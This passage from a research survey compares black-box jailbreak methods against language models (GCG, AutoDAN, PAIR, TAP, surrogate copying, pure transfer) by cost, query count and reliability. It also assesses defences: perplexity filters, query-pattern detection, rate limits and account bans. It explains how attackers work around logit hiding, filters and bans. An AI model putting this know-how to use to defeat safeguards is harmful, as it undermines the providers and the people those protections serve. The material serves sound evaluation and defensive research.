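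The table gives success rates on 50 requests, as measured by a version of Llama Guard. The AutoDAN attack evolves new prompts from hand-written ones.

| Attack on the surrogate | Target | Surrogate not trained on the target | 1,000 answers | 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 80% | 80% |
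| | GPT-4o mini | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The gains on GPT-3.5 Turbo are large, but they mostly disappear on the newer GPT-4o mini. On a second set of 60 requests, which were more realistic, no attack against GPT-4o mini succeeded on more than 5% of them. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. The 92% result drops to 52% when the judge is a check for refusal phrases.

Some of the gain may have come from weakening the surrogate's refusals rather than from imitating the target. Before the extra training, GCG had a 0% success rate on the surrogate, so it produced no working suffixes to try on the target. Mu and colleagues also trained the surrogate on a general dataset, apparently with its original answers instead of the target's. GCG then succeeded on the surrogate every time, and its suffixes worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the target's answers raised this to 92%.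 Both effects therefore seem to matter about equally.

The method also depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. The researchers trained four other open models on 20,000 of the target's answers. GCG succeeded at least 96% of the time on each of these models but never on the target, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an attacker who tested only on the surrogates would not have known that the attack failed.

### Limits on copying

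A thousand harmless questions is very little traffic for a commercial service, so limits aimed at bulk copying would probably not stop this kind of preparation. Terms of use that forbid training on a model's answers give the provider grounds to close an account, but the provider would first have to notice the copying, and someone preparing a jailbreak already intends to break its rules.

Copying is hard to detect when the questions look ordinary. Two of the three detectors that Liu and colleagues tested recognised a copying method that generates its own templates and follow-up questions, but questions drawn from a fixed public pool were hard to tell from normal use. The defence in *Let Them Steal* (2026) exploits copiers' efforts to get the most information from each query, so it may have less effect on someone who takes questions from a public dataset.

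Providers can also alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training a copy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one such defence hindered the method that uses generated questions but had little effect on direct training. Hidden signals meant to identify a copy often did not appear after training. These experiments used open models in a laboratory, so they did not measure how well commercial providers can use account histories and other private data to detect copying.

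The final attack prompt is easier to detect than the queries used to prepare it. In tests by Mu and colleagues, a Meta classifier designed to detect jailbreaks flagged all three GCG prompts for each request and half of the AutoDAN prompts. Their method reduces the number of suspicious queries during the search, but they acknowledge that it does not hide the final prompt. GCQ is even easier to detect because it sends the target unusual strings throughout the search. Hayase and colleagues expected a filter for improbable text to catch these strings.

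### Which attacks need the target's scores

Withholding scores stops GCQ and PAL in their published forms but leaves copying and pure transfer intact.

| Method | What it needs from the target | If the target returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| GCQ | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | Stops working |
| PAL | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens, plus replies if the attacker fits the surrogate | Stops working |
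| Model Leeching | Answers to many questions on one task | Still works |
| Benign data mirroring | Answers to ordinary requests | Still works |
| Pure transfer | Nothing during the search | Still works |

If an interface hides log-probabilities but accepts a logit bias, an attacker can still estimate them by binary search on the bias. This takes about ten times as many queries as GCQ usually needed before OpenAI's March 2024 change, so a string that cost 10 cents then would cost about $1 at the same prices.

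For interfaces that return only text, Sitawarin and colleagues suggested replacing the missing score with a judge model's grade or a measure of text similarity. A surrogate could still propose and filter candidates, but the final choice would depend on a much coarser signal.

Some newer attacks need neither scores nor a surrogate. *LASH* (2026) combines prompts from several existing jailbreak methods and uses only the target's replies to guide the search. It reports an average success rate of 74.5% across six models under its stricter judging method, using 30 queries to the target on average.

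## Comparing cost and reliability

An attack that needs 30 queries is not necessarily cheaper than one that needs 3,000. An attacker can pay in five ways:

- target queries, which rate limits and account bans restrict;
- billed tokens, meaning the text sent and received that the provider charges for;
- local computing, such as running a surrogate or an attacker model;
- human preparation, such as writing templates, choosing target strings and reading replies;
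- risk of detection, meaning the chance that the provider closes the account or fixes the weakness.

### Why query counts mislead

Researchers adopted query counts from work on attacks against image classifiers, where other expenses are small. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that the count is misleading for language models because most providers charge by the token and many attacks do much of their computation outside the target model. A PAL scoring query requests one token of output, while a TAP query requests a full reply, which GPT-4 then grades at extra cost. Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that GCG's 256,000 loss evaluations would cost $18, or about 0.007 cents each, if an attacker could send them to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

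In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) counted forward passes instead, where one pass is one run of a model over its input. GCG needs 256,000 forward passes, plus 500 backward passes for the gradients. PAIR needs up to 60 replies each from the target and the attacker model, which at 500 tokens per reply comes to 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge. GCG therefore uses about 4,000 times as many queries as PAIR, but only about four times as many forward passes. Forward passes also vary in compute, since a large model needs more per pass than a small one.

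The table shows what an attacker needs and pays for each main method. The success rates come from tests with different requests, judges and budgets, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method | Access needed | Main costs | Reported success (model, year) | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a hand-written template | Log-probabilities | Human preparation, up to 100,000 scored inputs | 100% (Llama-2-Chat-7B, 2024) | About 50% without a suffix from an easier request |
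| RAL | Log-probabilities, logit bias | Up to 25,000 queries | 26% (Llama-2-7B, 2024) | Budget runs out early in the search |
| GCQ | Log-probabilities, logit bias | Queries, plus a local surrogate | 86% of exact strings (GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 2024) | Long target strings |
| PAL, surrogate fitted | Log-probabilities, logit bias | Up to 25,000 queries, rented graphics card | 74% (GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, 2024) | Stops working without scores |
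| TAP | Text | Attacker and evaluator models | 88% (GPT-4o, 2024) | A weak evaluator ends the search too early |
| Comparisons made by the target | Text | Up to 200 queries per jailbreak | 40% (Claude Sonnet 4, 2025) | Target may refuse to compare |
| Fine-tuning losses | Fine-tuning account | Training jobs | 65% to 82% of prompt injections (Gemini models, 2025) | Provider can restrict the settings |
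| Benign data mirroring with GCG | Text | Up to 20,000 harmless queries, training a surrogate | 92% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024); 2% (GPT-4o mini, 2024) | Copy may not share the target's weaknesses |
| Pure transfer, any of four suffixes | None during the search | Local computing, paid once | 46.9% (GPT-4, 2023); 2.1% (Claude 2, 2023) | Target may not share the surrogate's weaknesses |

### Reusing one surrogate search

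Pure transfer is the only method in the table whose search cost doesn't grow with the number of requests. Suppose an attacker spends $6 on a surrogate search and reuses the result on 100 requests. If 46% of the requests succeed, roughly the rate Zou and colleagues reported for GPT-4, the search costs about 13 cents per success. If 2% succeed, roughly the rate they reported for Claude 2, it costs $3 per success. These figures leave out the small charge for sending each prompt.

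The number of requests matters as much as the transfer rate. If a search on the target costs 50 cents per success, the surrogate is cheaper over 100 requests when more than 12% of them succeed. Over ten requests it can't be cheaper, because each success would cost 60 cents even if all ten succeeded.

Retrying a failed suffix does little to overcome poor transfer. A transfer rate of 2% usually means that the suffix works on two requests in 100. With greedy decoding, the same prompt gives nearly the same reply every time, so 50 attempts per request would still succeed on only about two of the 100. If each attempt instead had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts on one request would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Random sampling helps on requests where the model sometimes complies. For the rest, the attacker needs a different suffix, preferably from a different surrogate.

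### How much each query reveals

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to calculate how many queries an attacker needs from how much each reply reveals. They call what the attacker wants to learn T. It could be whether an attack succeeds, or the text of a hidden system prompt. Z is everything the interface returns for one query, including any token scores or written reasoning. They measure what Z reveals about T by their mutual information, in bits:

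I(Z;T) = E[log₂(p(z,t) / (p(z) · p(t)))]

Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no. A reply that is always right reveals 1 bit of information about T. A reply that is right 75% of the time reveals 0.19 bits, and one that is right half the time reveals nothing.

Kaneko and Baldwin then claim that an attacker who accepts a probability of error of at most ε needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

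For an error of 1%, the numerator is 6.64, so the attacker would need at least 7 queries if each reply carries 1 bit of information, or 36 if each carries 0.19 bits. Halving the information in each reply doubles the number of queries needed.

The result assumes that T stays fixed during the attack and that each reply depends only on the current query, T and fresh randomness. The attacker may choose each query based on earlier replies. The version above also assumes that, for a given T, the replies are independent draws from one distribution.

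The formula overstates the minimum number of queries needed for yes-or-no questions. If the reply is always right, one query is enough, but the formula gives seven. If it is right 75% of the time, an attacker who takes the majority answer from 19 queries is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the formula gives 36. The proof fails because a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so an argument based on information alone can't show that more than about 1/I queries are needed. For a long hidden string, the formula is a valid lower bound but far too low. Recovering a system prompt with 100 bits of uncertainty at 99% reliability would take at least 98 bits, while the formula gives 6.64.

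The theorem also fits jailbreaks poorly. A jailbreaker can usually see whether a reply is harmful, and the hard part is finding a prompt that produces a harmful one. In the theorem, T is a fixed fact that the attacker uncovers, but whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the prompt.

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, to extract system prompts, jailbreak the models or recover text the models had been trained to forget. They estimated the mutual information I(Z;T) with a small trained network. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw logits needed about 100, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen.

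For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries was nearly inversely proportional to the estimated information. Exact inverse proportionality gives a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased the request and ignored the replies, the average slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. According to the text, no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but the results table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, which is unsurprising for one of 21 tests.

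The jailbreak figures depend on a weak test, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply. The experiments support the general rule that adaptive attacks are faster when the model's output reveals more information, but a provider could not use the formula to set a safe query limit.

### Ten models under the same limits

A fairer comparison gives every attack the same requests, judge and defences. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared five attacks this way on ten small open models, using 300 requests from HarmBench. Every model had the safety instructions from Llama 2's system prompt. They also counted each attack's floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) so that the comparison wouldn't depend on hardware.

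Their fluency filter checks how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large collection of text. For every stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, it calculates the perplexity:

PPL = (Π 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7)

Text has a perplexity of 100 if each token has a probability of 1 in 100 given the tokens before it. The filter rejects text with a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. It stopped nearly all the suffixes from plain GCG and random search, so the researchers restricted each attack to text that would pass.

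| Attack | Average, no filter | Average, adapted to the filter | Llama-2-7B, adapted | Vicuna-13B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a template | 89% | 82% | 63% | 95% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 24% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 0% | 55% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 2% | 17% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 5% | 32% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching over tokens works better than having a language model write the prompts. Most of that advantage comes from one attack, the template-based random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. GCG, which has no template, leads AutoDAN by only five points. The operation count excludes the skilled work of writing the template, so the comparison favors the attack that needed the most human preparation.

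Success rates depend heavily on the test. PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna-13B without the filter, but Chao and colleagues had reported 88% on a model of the same name. The requests, system prompt and judge were different.

In a test with 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the filter lowered the success rate of random search from 90% to 62% and raised the median amount of computing by about half. A filter based on Llama-2's own probabilities gave the same 62%, but the attack then needed almost seven times as much computing as with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computing creates a false sense of security. It would still deter some attackers, but the protection would weaken as computing became cheaper.

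A stricter filter that let through 95% of ordinary text kept the success rate of random search to about 25% or less on Llama-2-7B. It would also block legitimate requests, especially those not written in English. Even the lenient threshold rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

### How judge errors change the cost

Judge errors affect cost as well as success rates, because an attacker may pay for successes that aren't real. If a share s of attacks truly succeed, the reported rate is:

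reported rate = s × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − s) × false alarm rate

Boreiko and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for 2,000 replies. The classifier released with HarmBench missed 18% of the successes and counted 4% of the failures as successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 46% would appear as 40%, and a true rate of 2% as 5.6%. In the $6 example, the apparent cost per success would rise from 13 to 15 cents at the 46% rate but fall from $3 to $1.08 at the 2% rate. This judge overestimates success rates below 18% and underestimates higher ones.

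Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two human-labelled datasets. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. JADES's developers had built the first dataset, which may have favoured it, but it was also the most accurate on the second.

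A judge can have high overall accuracy even when many of the replies it flags are harmless. In Mu's second set, where 73 of 330 replies were real successes, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were harmful.

The same judge's accuracy can also vary widely between tests. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 92% of replies in the test by Boreiko and colleagues and 88.3% in one of Mu's sets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy fell to 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests. This test was harder because another judge had already wrongly marked every harmless reply in it as harmful.

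One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. On Gemma-3-1B, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Precision has to be measured separately for each attack, because it falls as real successes become rarer. In the example above, at a true success rate of 2%, only 29% of the replies that HarmBench's classifier labeled harmful would actually be harmful.

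The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting a success. Adding more judges helped less, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) offers an explanation for the false alarms: jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it may agree to help and then give a poor answer. Judges can also miss harmful replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the replies could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

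### Small tests and hidden settings

Many attacks seem to differ in strength only because they are tested on so few requests. Beyer and colleagues note that common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use as few as 40 or 50. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

In tests on 50 requests, PAL succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 74% of the time (95% confidence interval about 60% to 85%), and TAP succeeded 58% of the time (43% to 72%). This 16-point gap is weak evidence that PAL is better, although the overlap between the intervals doesn't prove that the attacks are equally good. Even if none of 100 requests succeed, an attack's true success rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

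Minor settings can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable configurations. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced the success rate from 77% to 71%. Using a different chat template, which separates the user's text from the model's, raised it to 85%. Removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%.

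That last result is surprising because developers often use system prompts to make models safer. Boreiko and colleagues chose Llama 2's system prompt for that reason, and GCG succeeded on only 10% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B in their test. The two studies also used different requests, and Beyer and colleagues counted a success if the suffix from any step of the search worked. An attacker who can't see a product's system prompt therefore can't tell whether a success rate measured without it is too high or too low.

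Some published suffixes could not work through a real interface. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of GCG often allow control tokens and other input that a user couldn't send as text.

Deployed products may also have separate filters for inputs and outputs. Suppose a model complies with 46% of attack prompts, an input filter lets through 30% of them, and an output filter lets through half of the harmful replies. If these events are independent, the attack succeeds about 7% of the time. A search guided only by the model's scores could keep improving a prompt that the input filter will always block. An attacker who learns only whether a message was accepted or blocked can still search, but each attempt reveals at most one bit of information.

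A provider can also change the model without notice, which is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open models. If an attack worked in March and fails in May, the attack may be unreliable or the model may have changed. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by rerunning old prompts at regular intervals and, where the interface allows it, using logprob checks like those of Chauvin and colleagues.

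### Detecting repeated queries

Attacks that search on the target send it many similar queries. GCQ changes one token at a time, so if a request and its suffix total 40 tokens, each new candidate shares 39 with the one it came from. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern. The provider stores a compact description of each query, measures how far each new query is from the stored ones, and raises an alarm if too many are too close.

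Results on classifiers were mixed. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a later detector, Blacklight, cut some attacks' success rates to as low as 0%. The same year, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) showed that attacks adapted to Blacklight and three other detectors did much better against them.

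The 2019 detector also reset after each alarm. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue.

These results don't show how well detection would work for language models. Sitawarin and colleagues suggested detection as a defence but were unsure whether it would be effective. A suffix search should be the easiest attack to detect, because it sends many nearly identical queries. PAIR and TAP send fewer queries and reword them, so a detector would have to compare their meaning. Zhang and colleagues' attacks averaged between 5 and 450 queries, and the shortest would leave a detector little to compare. Pure transfer may need only one query per request.

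Harmless queries can also resemble each other, which *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns is a problem for detectors that compare individual queries. The problem could be serious for language models, because a company's software may send the same instructions thousands of times a day with only the customer's name changed. If a provider had a million such users and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find ten attackers.

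The trap tokens of Du and colleagues need no record of earlier queries, because a single message can expose a suffix that contains one.

### Rate limits and account bans

Rate limits mainly slow an attacker down. At 60 queries a minute, a search with 25,000 queries takes about seven hours. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would stretch it to 25 days, but would also restrict the many businesses that send far more than that. Neither limit would affect an attack that needs 30 queries.

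Account bans also affect long searches more than short ones. If each query carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ban, an attacker would lose about 25 accounts over 25,000 queries, but would have only a 3% chance of losing one over 30 queries. How much bans hinder an attacker depends on how easy it is to open new accounts and whether the provider can link them through payment details or other records.

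There is little public evidence of how often providers ban attackers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries for judgment frequently led to account suspensions, which made large tests on closed models impractical. The paper gives no numbers and doesn't say which providers suspended accounts or after how many queries. The suspensions suggest that some providers check the content of messages, which could catch an attack that sends only a few queries.

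Bans also make published success rates less reliable. If a provider closes a researcher's account partway through a test, the results cover only the requests sent before the ban, which may not be typical of the full set. An attacker with stolen or disposable accounts can continue after a ban, so tests by researchers who follow the provider's rules may understate what such an attacker could do.
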